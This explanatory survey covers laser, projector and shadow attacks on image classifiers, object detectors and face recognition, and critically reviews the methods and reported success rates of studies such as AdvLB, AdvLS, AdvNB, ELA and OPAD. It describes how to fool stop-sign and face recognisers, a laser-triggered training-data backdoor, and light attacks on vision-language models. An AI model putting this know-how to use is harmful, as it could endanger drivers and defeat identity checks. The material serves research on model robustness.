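# Laser, projected-light and shadow attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

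## What is a light-based attack on image recognition?

A light-based attack makes an image-recognition system err by changing only the visible light that falls on an object or scene. An attacker may point a laser at a road sign, project a pattern onto it, or block the sun to cast a shadow across it. Nothing touches the sign, and the attack ends when the light or shadow is removed. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, call these methods optical attacks and contrast them with stickers and painted textures, which alter the object itself. They identify interference from surrounding light as the main weakness of optical attacks.

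The term "light-based attack" covers visible light that reaches an ordinary camera by way of the object or scene. It excludes beams aimed straight into the lens, stickers placed over the lens, and infrared light, which *Invisible Mask* (2018) used against face recognition because bystanders cannot see it.

### Classifiers, detectors and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label, normally the class with the highest probability, such as "stop sign" at 0.97. A detector also locates each object, returning a box (four numbers that fix two corners), a confidence score and a class. The system normally discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so a detector can fail by reporting nothing as well as by naming the wrong class. The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats detectors as the harder target in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because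 the attacker must defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image's pixels. The model then receives x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change, which is usually too small for a person to notice. This requires access to the image file or to the link between the camera and the model. A physical attacker has neither, and must instead change the scene in front of the camera.

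A physical attack adds two steps to a digital one, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe as manufacturing and re-sampling in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The attacker first prints or projects the computed pattern. A camera then records it at some angle and distance, in some light, and adds its own noise. Both steps lose detail, which is why physical patterns tend to be bolder than digital ones. A digital test of a light-based attack avoids both losses by simulating the light on a stored image. A physical test casts real light or shadow and records the result with a camera.

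In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. For example, someone who has downloaded an open-source face recogniser can compute how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, for example by sending photographs to an online service and reading the labels it returns. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. An attack transfers when it works against a model other than the one the attacker optimised it on. For instance, a pattern computed on an open-source face recogniser may also fool a commercial one.

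Expectation over transformation is a way of designing a pattern that still works when seen through a camera. The attacker optimises the average result over random changes of angle, distance, brightness and background. For a road sign, the attacker scores each candidate pattern on many simulated views, including tilted, small and dim ones, and keeps the pattern with the best average. Wang, Yao and colleagues list typical ranges, including rotation by up to 15 degrees either way and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original size.

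### How light changes a recorded colour

Most of what light can and cannot do to a picture follows from one approximate relation:

$$\text{recorded colour} \approx \text{reflectance} \times (\text{ambient light} + \text{added light})$$

Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects. It differs for red, green and blue, so the relation holds separately for each color. Ambient light is the light already falling on the object from the sun, sky or lamps.

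Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a recent projector attack, write out a fuller version. In theirs, the projector's optics blur the pattern slightly, the reflected amount depends on the material and the viewing direction, and reflected ambient light enters as a separate term. The camera then applies a tone curve and clips the result:

$$I = \text{clamp}\big((L_{\text{out}} + L_{\text{amb}})^{1/\gamma},\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

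Here L_out is the projector light reflected by the surface, L_amb is the ambient contribution, and γ is the constant of the tone curve. Because of clipping, once a spot reaches the camera's maximum, shining more light on it does not change its recorded value.

The lumen measures the total visible light that a source emits, and the lux measures the light arriving at a surface. The US Federal Trade Commission puts a traditional 60-watt bulb at about 800 lumens. The *lux* entry in the CIE's international lighting vocabulary defines one lux as one lumen spread evenly over one square metre. A living room in the evening may have 50 lux, an office 320 to 500, an overcast day around 1,000, and direct sunlight 32,000 to 100,000. If a lens could direct all of the bulb's light onto a one-square-metre sign, it would add 800 lux, which would more than double the light on the sign in an office but increase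 it by at most 2.5% in direct sunlight.

A laser or projector can add light to a surface but cannot remove it. Suppose an office is lit at 500 lux, and black paint that reflects 5% of the light sits next to white paint that reflects 90%. To make the black look as bright as the white, an attacker would have to add 8,500 lux to the black part alone. In sunlight of 50,000 lux, the attacker would have to add 850,000 lux. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, an early projector experiment, call it impossible to turn a dark colour white by adding light, which is roughly true in most real settings. They also point out that a projector cannot show black, so a "black" pixel is just a place that gets less light than its surroundings.

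(There is an indirect route to darkening. A camera on automatic exposure may respond to a bright spot by dimming the whole picture, and Nichols and Jasper warn that colour balance can shift in the same way.)

A shadow blocks part of the ambient light rather than adding light, so every surface inside it gets darker. Those surfaces rarely look black, because light from the sky and nearby walls still reaches them. Red, green and blue light dim roughly together, so a shadow turns a red sign dark red but cannot make it blue.

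Ink replaces a surface's reflectance, so a printed patch can put black beside white or saturated blue on a red sign, and its reflectances stay the same in any weather. Projected blue light on red paint depends on how much blue the paint reflects, which may be very little. The range of colours a light-based attack can produce therefore changes with the surface and the time of day.

### What a success rate counts

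The standard measure is the attack success rate, which papers define differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition for classifiers, which is the number of adversarial examples that fool the model divided by the number tried. In a targeted attack, an example counts as a success only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen label.

A trial is one photograph in tests with still images and usually one frame in tests with video. One drive past one sign produces hundreds of nearly identical frames, so a 90% success rate over a thousand frames may come from a single sign on a single evening. For detectors, the success rate is often the share of frames in which the object gets no box. Guo and colleagues count objects instead of frames, call this measure the disappearance rate, and distinguish it from other detector measures such as the drop in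 mean average precision, an accuracy score that covers both finding and classifying objects. A frame in which the detector draws the box but assigns the wrong class counts as a success under some rules and a failure under others.

These numbers mean little without the error rate when nobody is attacking. Suppose a researcher photographs a stop sign 100 times at dusk with light projected on it, and the classifier gets 60 of the pictures wrong. A 60% success rate is accurate, but misleading on its own if the classifier also gets 45 pictures wrong when they are taken from the same positions without the projector. The light has then added 15 errors. If the classifier fails at those 45 positions with or without the light, the attack fooled it on 15 of the 55 pictures it would otherwise have got right, or 27%.

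### The first experiments, 2018 to 2020

Nichols and Jasper's experiment included the controls that such a comparison needs. They worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with a projector, a webcam and a ResNet38, a convolutional network. Convolutional networks, which process an image with small local filters, were the standard design for image recognition at the time. The network sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a research dataset of very small images.

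Nichols and Jasper began with a printed picture of a horse on a wall. The projector threw a dark square of 32 by 32 pixels with one coloured pixel in it, which covered a sizeable area on the wall. Only five numbers could vary, describing that pixel's position and colour. They chose these numbers using differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates, alters them and retains the better ones. They projected each candidate, photographed it and scored the photograph with the network, so the search needed only the network's outputs. The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. For a toy car, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" rose to 57%.

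In a second round, they tested one figurine for each of the ten classes under four lighting conditions: ambient light alone, plain white light from the projector, white light with one pixel at a random place, and white light with one pixel chosen by the search. They took 20 pictures per condition and 200 for the search. For four figurines (automobile, bird, horse and ship), the mean probability of the correct class was at least 0.999 in all four conditions. For the other six, it was as follows.

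| Figurine | Ambient light | White light | Random pixel | Optimised pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

Plain white light accounted for most of the effect. The optimised pixel gave the lowest mean for only two figurines, the deer and the dog, and for the cat and the frog its mean was higher than that of white light with no pattern. These means slightly understate how well the search did, because they include its poor early candidates. Its best single results were sometimes clearly lower (0.144 for the deer, against 0.242 under white light), but it also used ten times as many pictures, which made a low result by chance more likely.

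Nichols and Jasper count six of the ten classes as "disrupted", which means that confidence fell, not always that the label was wrong. The truck's probability never fell below 0.507, so "truck" remained the top answer in every picture. The light disrupted the yellow toy car used in the first round but not the red one that replaced it in the second. With one figurine per class, it is impossible to tell whether the network is weak on frogs in general or only on that particular figurine. Nichols and Jasper also found that small changes in distance and orientation made the results vary widely even before they added any light, and they repositioned each figurine for the highest baseline score before recording. The experiment shows that projected light can disrupt a small classifier in an office, but it provides little evidence that the pattern mattered.

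Light-based attacks next targeted face recognition systems, which turn a face into a list of numbers and accept a match when two lists are similar enough. An attacker can try either to impersonate someone else or to avoid being recognised. In *VLA* (2019), Shen, Liao and colleagues projected light onto the face and tried to hide it from people nearby. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the projector rapidly alternates between two frames, one carrying the perturbation and the other carrying colours that conceal it. The eye blends the two frames together, but a camera with a short exposure can capture the perturbation alone. Shen and colleagues also grouped similar neighbouring colours into larger regions, which made the pattern more robust than one built pixel by pixel, according to a later survey, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against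 Face Recognition Systems* (2024).

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, ran the larger live test, with 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting. To account for how the camera captured the projector's colours, they first built a simple projector-camera model. Their software projected known colours on a white background, photographed them and fitted a function from one set to the other. The method assumes that the camera's image of the lit face is the sum of its image of the face and its image of the added light. Under the reflectance relation this is only roughly true, because skin, unlike a white background, reflects some colours more strongly than others.

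Nguyen and colleagues used a faster variant of expectation over transformation to handle head movements. The full method computes the model's error separately for every shifted, rotated or resized copy of the face. They instead averaged the copies into one image and computed the error on that image and the original. This was less accurate but fast enough to attack in real time.

Twenty-five volunteers tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. In the white-box tests, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, two open-source recognisers published in 2015 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded against a commercial system, using patterns computed on FaceNet. This result is the closest to a real attack, but with only 25 attempts its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 79%. Ten other volunteers tried to avoid recognition. All ten succeeded against each open-source model, and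 seven succeeded against the commercial system.

Nguyen and colleagues used a generous rule for counting impersonations. The camera recorded each volunteer for about 30 seconds, and the attempt succeeded if any captured image scored above the match threshold. They set that threshold so that one comparison in 10,000 between different people would pass by accident. At 30 frames a second, each recording gives about 900 comparisons, so the chance of at least one accidental match could be as high as 9% for a randomly chosen pair of people. The reported success rate was far higher, at 23 out of 25, so the light clearly had an effect. But the results don't include a test of the same volunteers without the light, and in one series the volunteers imitated the five people in a database who already resembled them most, which makes accidental matches more likely.

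Nguyen and colleagues also recorded that attempts failed when strong ambient or directional light overpowered the projection, when the projector was out of focus, or when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected a face. They did not measure how much ambient light was too much.

Work on faces has continued with *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which uses a projector to impersonate several people and to get past liveness detection, the check that a real person is present. Much of the later research moved to road signs and everyday objects. AdvLB optimises a laser beam, OPAD and SLAP compute projected patterns for a particular surface, and shadow attacks need no added light source. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that most light-based attacks targeted convolutional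 networks, and instead attacks vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them.

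## How does a laser beam or laser spot make a classifier err?

Five numbers can describe a laser beam in a photograph, so an attacker can search for a harmful beam without designing a whole picture. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Adversarial Laser Beam* to build AdvLB, the best-known laser attack. They attacked ResNet50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large research dataset. AdvLB is a black-box, untargeted attack that uses only the confidence the network assigns to the correct class.

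### The beam and the search

AdvLB treats the beam as a straight bright line across the photograph, with these parameters:

- Wavelength (λ), from 380 to 750 nanometres, sets the colour. Software converts it to amounts of red, green and blue.
- Angle (r) and intercept (b) fix the position of the line, which follows y = tan(r)·x + b.
- Width (w), in pixels, has an upper limit so that the beam does not hide too much of the picture.
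- Intensity (α) represents the power of the laser.

The line also dims along its length by an inverse-square law. This is a rough approximation, because the law describes light spreading from a point, while a laser beam stays narrow.

If θ stands for the full list of parameters, x for the original photograph and l_θ for an image of the beam on a black background, the simulated attack is a sum:

$$x_\theta = \text{clip}(x + l_\theta)$$

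A pixel on the red part of a stop sign might have red, green and blue values of 180, 30 and 40. A green beam that adds 200 to the green value changes them to 180, 230 and 40, a yellowish green. The beam changes the white lettering much less, because the green value can't go above 255. A pixel there with all three values at 235 becomes 235, 255 and 235, which still looks nearly white.

This sum leaves out reflectance. Red paint reflects little green light, so a real green laser would brighten it less than the white letters beside it. A laser's light is concentrated enough to partly offset this, but the simulation is least reliable where the beam and the paint have very different colours.

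AdvLB looks for the beam that gives the correct class y the lowest confidence f_y:

$$\arg\min_{\theta} f_y(x_\theta)$$

A greedy search can find a beam that makes the classifier err. It changes the beam slightly and keeps only the changes that lower the classifier's confidence in its original label. Suppose ResNet50 labels a photograph "street sign" with confidence 0.92, and the search has already found a beam at 40 degrees that lowers this to 0.74. The algorithm picks one parameter and a step size at random, say the angle and 5 degrees. It draws the beam at 45 degrees and queries the network, which returns 0.78, so it rejects that change. It then tries 35 degrees, gets 0.61 and keeps the new angle. The next step might alter the width or the colour. The search ends when another label overtakes "street sign" or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

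A greedy search can get stuck at a beam that no single small change improves, even though a very different beam would work. AdvLB therefore starts again from a new random beam, up to 200 times. Duan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly without a beam. The success rate was 72.8% with one start, 89.6% with 50, 92.2% with 100 and 95.1% with 200. With 200 starts, an attack took 834 queries on average.

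The 95.1% figure was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each photograph got its own beam, which could cross any part of the picture, and the algorithm could test hundreds of beams on the same image it was scored on. ImageNet's classes also make untargeted errors easy to cause, because they include more than a hundred dog breeds, and confusing two similar terriers counts as much as confusing a terrier with an unrelated object.

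### Tests with real laser pointers

Duan and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is hard to verify physically, because ordinary visual noise can also cause a wrong label. To reduce that noise, they placed a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background indoors. They photographed each object, ran AdvLB on the photograph using only the wavelengths of their blue, green and red laser pointers, and then reproduced the chosen beam by hand. The attack succeeded every time, and the three most likely labels were similar in the simulated and real pictures. They matched slightly less well for the red laser, whose beam was less sharp and harder for the camera to record. These results support the simulation for three objects, but they do not report how many photographs they took.

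In the outdoor test, the researchers aimed the laser at a stop sign. Nobody can reproduce an exact angle and position by hand at a distance, so they first ran the search on rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph to find a range of workable angles. The success rate was 77.43%. The paper does not give the number of photographs, but a correctly rounded 77.43% requires at least 226. It also omits the ambient light in lux, the distances, and the error rate on the same sign with the laser off. Without that error rate, the laser's share of the errors is unknown.

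ImageNet has a class for street signs but none specifically for stop signs. An attack in AdvLB's outdoor test therefore succeeded if a general-purpose classifier labelled the sign as something other than a street sign, such as a soap dispenser. The test did not include a recogniser trained on traffic signs, which would have a different and much shorter list of labels.

### How much does a fixed beam do?

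Duan and colleagues also tested beams without searching for effective settings. They added a line at a fixed angle of 45 degrees and width of 20 pixels to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the wavelength. The success rate was 34.03% at 380 nanometres (violet), 48.01% at 480 (blue), 58.93% at 580 (yellow) and 44.10% at 680 (red). In a separate test at 400 nanometres, widening the beam from 1 to 40 pixels raised the rate from 30.80% to 47.69%. They conclude that a single beam can cause errors on many different images.

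Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the beam. For the main test, Duan and colleagues selected photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, but they describe the photographs in the wavelength test only as randomly collected. When they compare ResNet50 with a version trained on random beams, they put its ordinary accuracy at 78.19%, so it gets about 22 photographs in 100 wrong without a laser. If those errors count as successes for the attack, the yellow beam added about 37 percentage points, which is 47% of the photographs that the network would otherwise have got right. The violet beam added 12 points, or 16%. The one-pixel beam, whose 30.80% success rate Duan and colleagues call impressive, added 9 points, or 11%.

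This correction assumes that they counted every wrong label. Their algorithm's stopping rule counts changed labels, so under that rule a photograph that was already mislabelled would count only if the beam changed that label. It is unclear from the paper which rule applies here. Under either rule, the yellow beam's effect is large and the one-pixel beam's is uncertain.

The wavelength test also varies brightness along with colour. A yellow beam raises both the red and green values of a pixel, while a deep red beam raises only the red value. Yellow may have worked best partly because it added more light. Duan and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They fixed intensity at 1.0 in these tests and left optimising it to later work, although they include it in their formal list of parameters.

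On 100 correctly classified photographs, with wavelength and width fixed, the success rate varied strongly with the beam's angle and intercept. Beams that crossed the centre of the image succeeded most often. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so those beams would have covered more of the subject.

### Why the label changes

Duan and colleagues sort the errors into two rough kinds. In the first, the beam's colour combines with the object's texture to form a new cue. The classifier mistook a hedgehog under a violet-blue beam for a cardoon, a thistle-like plant with blue-violet flowers and spiny leaves. It also mistook a king snake under a yellow beam for corn, and a loggerhead turtle under a blue beam for a jellyfish.

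In the second kind, the beam looks like something the network was trained to recognise. Duan and colleagues measured this by adding beams to ImageNet photographs and finding the class that gained the most predictions in each colour band. The table shows the percentage of all photographs for which that class was the network's top prediction, before and after the beam was added, and then the percentage for which it was among the top five.

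| | 380–470 nm | 470–560 nm | 560–650 nm | 650–740 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer: class with the largest gain | Feather boa | Tennis ball | Rapeseed | Volcano |
| Top answer: share before | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Top answer: share after | 2.20% | 2.46% | 1.94% | 2.14% |
| Top five: class with the largest gain | Feather boa | Spotlight | Candle | Goldfish |
| Top five: share before | 0.32% | 0.64% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
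| Top five: share after | 8.76% | 7.98% | 6.21% | 6.63% |

(The paper's text assigns "candle" to 380 nanometres, which conflicts with its own table. The yellow-to-red band in the table is the likelier one for a candle.)

Many of these pairings match in colour, since rapeseed flowers are yellow and erupting volcanoes glow red. Duan and colleagues also used class activation mapping, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a label. In their examples, a beam in the corner of a picture was enough to shift the network's prediction towards "bubble" or "volcano".

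Still, the favoured class was the top answer only about two percentage points more often, far less than the overall error rates of these beams, so most of the wrong labels must have been spread over many other classes. The resemblance helps explain why some images get a particular wrong label, but it is a weaker explanation for why a beam causes so many errors.

### Laser spots

*Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the line with a group of small round spots. Its attack, AdvLS, gives each spot a position and a colour, and adds the spots to the photograph as AdvLB adds its beam. For physical tests, it chooses the spots with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of random spot groups and scores each by the classifier's remaining confidence in the correct class. It then replaces the worst tenth with copies of the best tenth, mixes parameters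 between groups, randomly alters a few, and repeats until the label changes. Searching with a population is less likely to get stuck than following a single greedy path.

For the digital results, Hu and colleagues drew groups of 10 to 50 spots at random, without the genetic algorithm, and tested them on 1,000 photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly. They then tested the images that fooled ResNet50 on seven other convolutional networks. The table includes four of these networks, and each transfer rate is the share of those images that also fooled the other network.

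| | Random colours | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against ResNet50 | 75.8% | 82.6% | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Average queries | 237.6 | 204.9 | 143.0 | 241.3 |
| Transfer to Inception-v3 | 46.0% | 46.9% | 31.5% | 65.4% |
| Transfer to DenseNet | 64.6% | 67.2% | 54.5% | 75.7% |
| Transfer to GoogLeNet | 63.0% | 62.8% | 55.0% | 81.3% |
| Transfer to AlexNet | 95.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% |

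AdvLS had a lower success rate than AdvLB (95.1%) but needed far fewer queries. Random spots worked well even without a guided search, which suggests that ResNet50 is generally vulnerable to small bright blobs.

Green has the highest success rate in the table, but Hu and colleagues conclude that blue is the most harmful colour from another experiment, in which they varied the number of spots from 5 to 100. Success rates in that experiment reached about 50% with 15 spots and 70% with 35. The two results can both be true, because the table allows repeated draws with varying numbers of spots, while the other experiment compares colours at each fixed number. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

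In the transfer tests, blue spots did best, or tied for best, against all seven networks, and green spots did worst against five. If the transfer examples are the successes in the first row, green spots fooled both ResNet50 and Inception-v3 on about 276 of the 1,000 photographs, and blue spots on about 515. An attacker who can query ResNet50 would do best with green, but one who faces an unknown network would do better with blue. ResNet50 may be more vulnerable to green spots than the other networks are. Hu and colleagues used only green in their physical tests, for practical reasons.

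Those tests used ten spots. Indoors, all 25 photographs fooled ResNet50. Outdoors in daytime, 72 of 108 photographs of a stop sign fooled it, and Hu and colleagues ran the other networks on those 72. The reported percentages correspond to 29 photographs taken head-on, 28 at 30 degrees and 15 at 45 degrees. AlexNet and DenseNet misread all 72. Inception-v3 misread 3 of the 29 head-on photographs, 18 of the 28 at 30 degrees and 12 of the 15 at 45 degrees, and VGG19 followed a similar pattern. The spots seem unlikely to become so much more effective at an angle. A sign seen partly from the side may be harder for these networks to classify even without a laser, and Hu and colleagues report no photographs from the same positions with the lasers off.

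The wrong labels were again related to how the altered images looked. Many digital examples were misclassified as "hair slide", and Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet's pictures of hair slides often contain shiny plastic crystals. Others were misclassified as "petri dish" or "bubble".

Hu and colleagues call the spots covert and write that people can hardly see 15 of them in a digital image. But Chi and Msahli (2025), who studied thousands of laser-beam and laser-spot examples in *Laser Guard*, describe these attacks as visually conspicuous, with high contrast and distinctive patterns. A better argument that the attacks are stealthy is that the light can appear for only a moment.

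### Neon beams

The AdvNB attack in *Adversarial Neon Beam* (Hu, Shi and Li, 2022) casts soft round patches of coloured light meant to pass for part of a city street. Each patch is defined by its position, radius, intensity and colour. The algorithm tries many random patches, keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and adds more in the same way until the label changes. For physical tests, it uses expectation over transformation, randomly varying brightness, position and colour.

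With 20 simulated patches, AdvNB fooled ResNet50 on 84.4% of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, using 190 queries on average. When it attacked ten other classifiers directly, its success rate ranged from 76.4% on NF-ResNet50, a variant of ResNet50, to 96.2% on AlexNet, from 2012. Most of the wrong labels were from a few classes, mainly "shower curtain" and "mosquito net".

Hu and colleagues also report these networks' accuracy on the same photographs without added light: 79.6% for AlexNet, 87.6% for Inception-v3 and 90.8% for DenseNet. These figures help interpret the laser-spot results, which lack such a baseline. AlexNet misclassifies about one in five photographs chosen because ResNet50 gets them right, so its 96% or 97% transfer rates include some errors that would have happened anyway. Inception-v3's 65.4% transfer rate for blue spots is far above its ordinary error rate of about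 12% on such photographs.

In physical tests with up to four lamps, AdvNB succeeded on all 36 indoor photographs, which showed objects such as an acoustic guitar and a jersey. Outdoors, it succeeded on 108 of 132 photographs of street signs (81.82%). The outdoor success rate was 100% both head-on and at 30 degrees, but 33.3% at 45 degrees. These rates fit the total only if 36 photographs were taken at 45 degrees and 12 of them succeeded. However, the transfer results include rates such as 4.5% at 45 degrees, which are impossible with 12 photographs and point to 44 instead. The 45-degree figures are therefore in doubt, but the discrepancy is too small to account for the drop at that angle.

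Hu and colleagues present the 81.82% as an improvement on AdvLB's 77.43%. The tests used different signs, cameras and lighting, and nobody ran the two attacks side by side, so the four-point gap is not evidence that neon light works better than a laser.

### Adjusting the laser as the scene moves

All of these attacks choose their light for one view of an object. From a moving car, a sign appears to grow, shift and tilt from frame to frame, and Duan and colleagues name changing scenes as a weakness of AdvLB. Expectation over transformation is usually used to make printed patches work across such changes. Sun, Huang and Wei (2024) write in *Embodied Laser Attack* that it works less well for lasers because a plain beam has too few adjustable properties for one setting to suit every view.

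The ELA method changes the beam as the car approaches. The attacker cannot see through the car's camera, so in the first of the method's two parts, a small neural network estimates the sign's position and shape in that camera's picture. The network works from the car's position as seen by a fixed outside camera. For a round sign, it outputs the centre, two axes and tilt of an ellipse. In tests, the estimated and true sign areas overlapped by 91% to 97%.

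The second part is an agent, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). For each frame, it chooses the beam's slope, width and wavelength, starting from its choice for the previous frame. Training rewarded it for fooling a set of stand-in classifiers, doing so in few steps and keeping the beam narrow. Once trained, it picks a beam immediately, without needing any output from the victim's classifier.

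Sun and colleagues tested ELA mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three speed-limit signs and a stop sign, with 100 test frames for each sign. Their classifiers made no errors on the unaltered frames, a baseline that most laser studies lack. For comparison, they also ran AdvLB and AdvLS, with the light confined to the sign and no feedback during the final attack. The success rates below are against Inception-v3, one of the classifiers that ELA trained on.

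| Sign | AdvLB | AdvLS | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 5% | 60% |
| 60 | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| 90 | 15% | 17% | 76% |
| Stop | 6% | 1% | 40% |

ELA took 0.13 to 0.22 seconds per attack, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for AdvLB's search and 0.5 to 2.8 seconds for AdvLS's. On a different classifier, ResNet101, random beams succeeded on 0% to 13% of frames and the trained agent's beams on 39% to 65%, so most of the gain came from learning where to aim.

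AdvLB's success rate fell from 95.1% on ImageNet to between 1% and 15% here, which is at least as informative as ELA's success. Several conditions changed at once. The beam had to stay on the sign, the algorithm could no longer keep querying the network until it found a beam that worked, and the classifier was a specialist trained on very similar frames. These conditions are closer to those of a real attack on a car, and under them a beam chosen in advance rarely fooled the classifier.

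ELA also beat a fixed beam optimised with expectation over transformation on classifiers that neither method had trained on. The fixed beam succeeded on 0% to 46% of frames, depending on the sign and classifier, and ELA on 16% to 73%. The comparison was uneven because the fixed beam was optimised on only a tenth of the training data. Of the three unseen classifiers, GoogLeNet-V3 appears to share its design with Inception-v3, a training classifier, and ResNet101 is a deeper version of ResNet50, another training classifier. On DenseNet121, the clearest test of transfer, ELA succeeded on 73%, 48% and 49% of frames for the three speed-limit signs, but on only 16% for the stop sign.

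Sun and colleagues then filmed five short outdoor scenes in which one person held a stop sign and another walked towards it with a camera. They added the laser to the recordings with software, so this was a digital test on real video. ELA's success rates were 44% to 52% in the four scenes with cloud, a lane change, a narrow road and interfering light, and 68% at night. No experiment in the paper had a laser follow a sign as the camera moved, which is the hardest part of the proposal to carry out.

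### Laser studies since 2024

Later researchers have sought more control than a beam or a few spots alone can give. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a laser spot to trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. They added simulated spots to 5% of the training images and labelled those images "stop and yield". In a test set of 676 photographs, the resulting models gave that label to between 90.5% and 95.3% of real signs with a laser spot on them, depending on the spot's colour and shape. A model trained on clean data never gave that label, but the test did not count other errors. Unlike AdvLB and AdvLS, this attack requires access to the training data.

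*Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025) describes a different way to cause targeted errors. The method selects the few image points that matter most to the classifier, taking the laser's colour into account, and shapes the laser light into a pattern that falls on them. This makes the laser more like a projector, which can put different light on each part of a scene.

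Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, went the other way and removed the tuning altogether. They found that fixed versions of AdvLB and AdvLS still lowered object-recognition accuracy and disturbed the combination of camera images with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Their result fits the fixed-beam tests of 2021, in which an untuned yellow line already caused many errors. (Infrared laser reflections, the subject of *Invisible Reflections* (2024), fall outside the definition of a light-based attack.)

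Most of the laser results above concern convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2018. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* tests newer models, but with a coloured triangle of light instead of a laser. A genetic algorithm chose the triangle's position, size, shape and colour for each of 300 photographs. In digital tests on four CLIP models, which classify an image by matching it to written labels, accuracy fell from 93–98% to 11–36%. The simulated triangle was half-transparent and could take any colour, including dark ones. Real light cannot darken a surface, so some of those triangles may have no physical equivalent.

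## How does an attacker compute a projected pattern that survives a real surface?

A projector can put a different colour on every part of an object, which gives an attacker far more control than a laser beam with five adjustable numbers. But the camera records a distorted version of the attacker's pattern, because the projector changes the brightness values, the surface absorbs some colours more than others, and ambient light adds to the result. In an example from *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021), a classifier still recognises an object under an ordinary digital attack pattern, and misreads it only when the pattern allows for these distortions.

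Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, explain the problems with two obvious methods. One is to attack a photograph of the object digitally and then work out which projector image would reproduce the result. The digital attack ignores the projector's limits, so it may require extra light in a shadow that the projector cannot reach, or more light than the projector can emit. The other method is to measure the gradient physically, by changing each value in the pattern slightly and photographing the effect on the object. A projector image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, so each optimisation step would take that many projections and photographs.

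Most attacks use a projector-camera model, a fitted function that predicts the colour a camera records when a given colour is projected onto a given surface. OPAD, the attack in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, builds this function from a physical equation. SLAP, an attack on stop signs from the same year, fits a small neural network instead. More recent work on depth estimation uses no such model and runs the whole search on a real projector and camera.

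### The equation behind OPAD

The equation comes from research on projector displays. In *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, Nayar, Peri and colleagues wanted to show pictures on brick walls, doors and other patterned surfaces. A surface multiplies the light that falls on it, so a brick that reflects half as much as its neighbour looks half as bright, however bright the projector is. Nayar and colleagues measured how each point of the surface responded and adjusted the picture to compensate. On a screen painted with dark grey squares, the typical error, which in some cases had been more than 60 grey levels on a scale of 255, fell to less than 3.

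OPAD models the light at one pixel in three stages. The projector receives a colour f, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1.

- The projector's response, M, turns each value into an amount of light. Doubling a value does not usually double the light. M depends on the projector and not on the scene.
- The colour-mixing matrix, V, turns the projector's three colours into the camera's three colours. It is a 3 by 3 table, and each entry combines the colour of the projector's light, the reflectance of the surface and the sensitivity of the camera. The projector's green light also registers slightly in the camera's red channel, for example, so the entries off the diagonal are not zero.
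- The ambient contribution, b, is what the camera records at that point when the projector adds nothing.

Together they give the recorded colour g:

$$g = V\,M(f) + b$$

V and b vary across the object, while M is the same everywhere. The equation leaves out the camera's tone curve, so it treats recorded values as proportional to light. Nayar and colleagues measured their camera's curve separately and reversed it before they estimated V.

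OPAD needs six photographs to fit the model. The first shows the object under uniform grey light at level 85 of 255. In each of the next three, the projector raises one colour to 140. Raising red, for instance, shows how the projector's red light affects each of the camera's three channels.

OPAD recovers M from the last two photographs. One shows uniform grey at 140, and the other shows a pattern that contains all 256 brightness levels, repeated across the object. Because M is the same everywhere, one photograph of this pattern can replace 256 photographs of single levels. To compare spots that reflect different amounts of light, OPAD expresses each reading as a position between that spot's readings at 85 and 140. Suppose a pale spot reads 40 at the lower level and 100 at the upper one, while a dark spot reads 20 and 50. Readings of 70 on the pale spot and 35 on the dark spot are both halfway,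 so they correspond to the same projector output.

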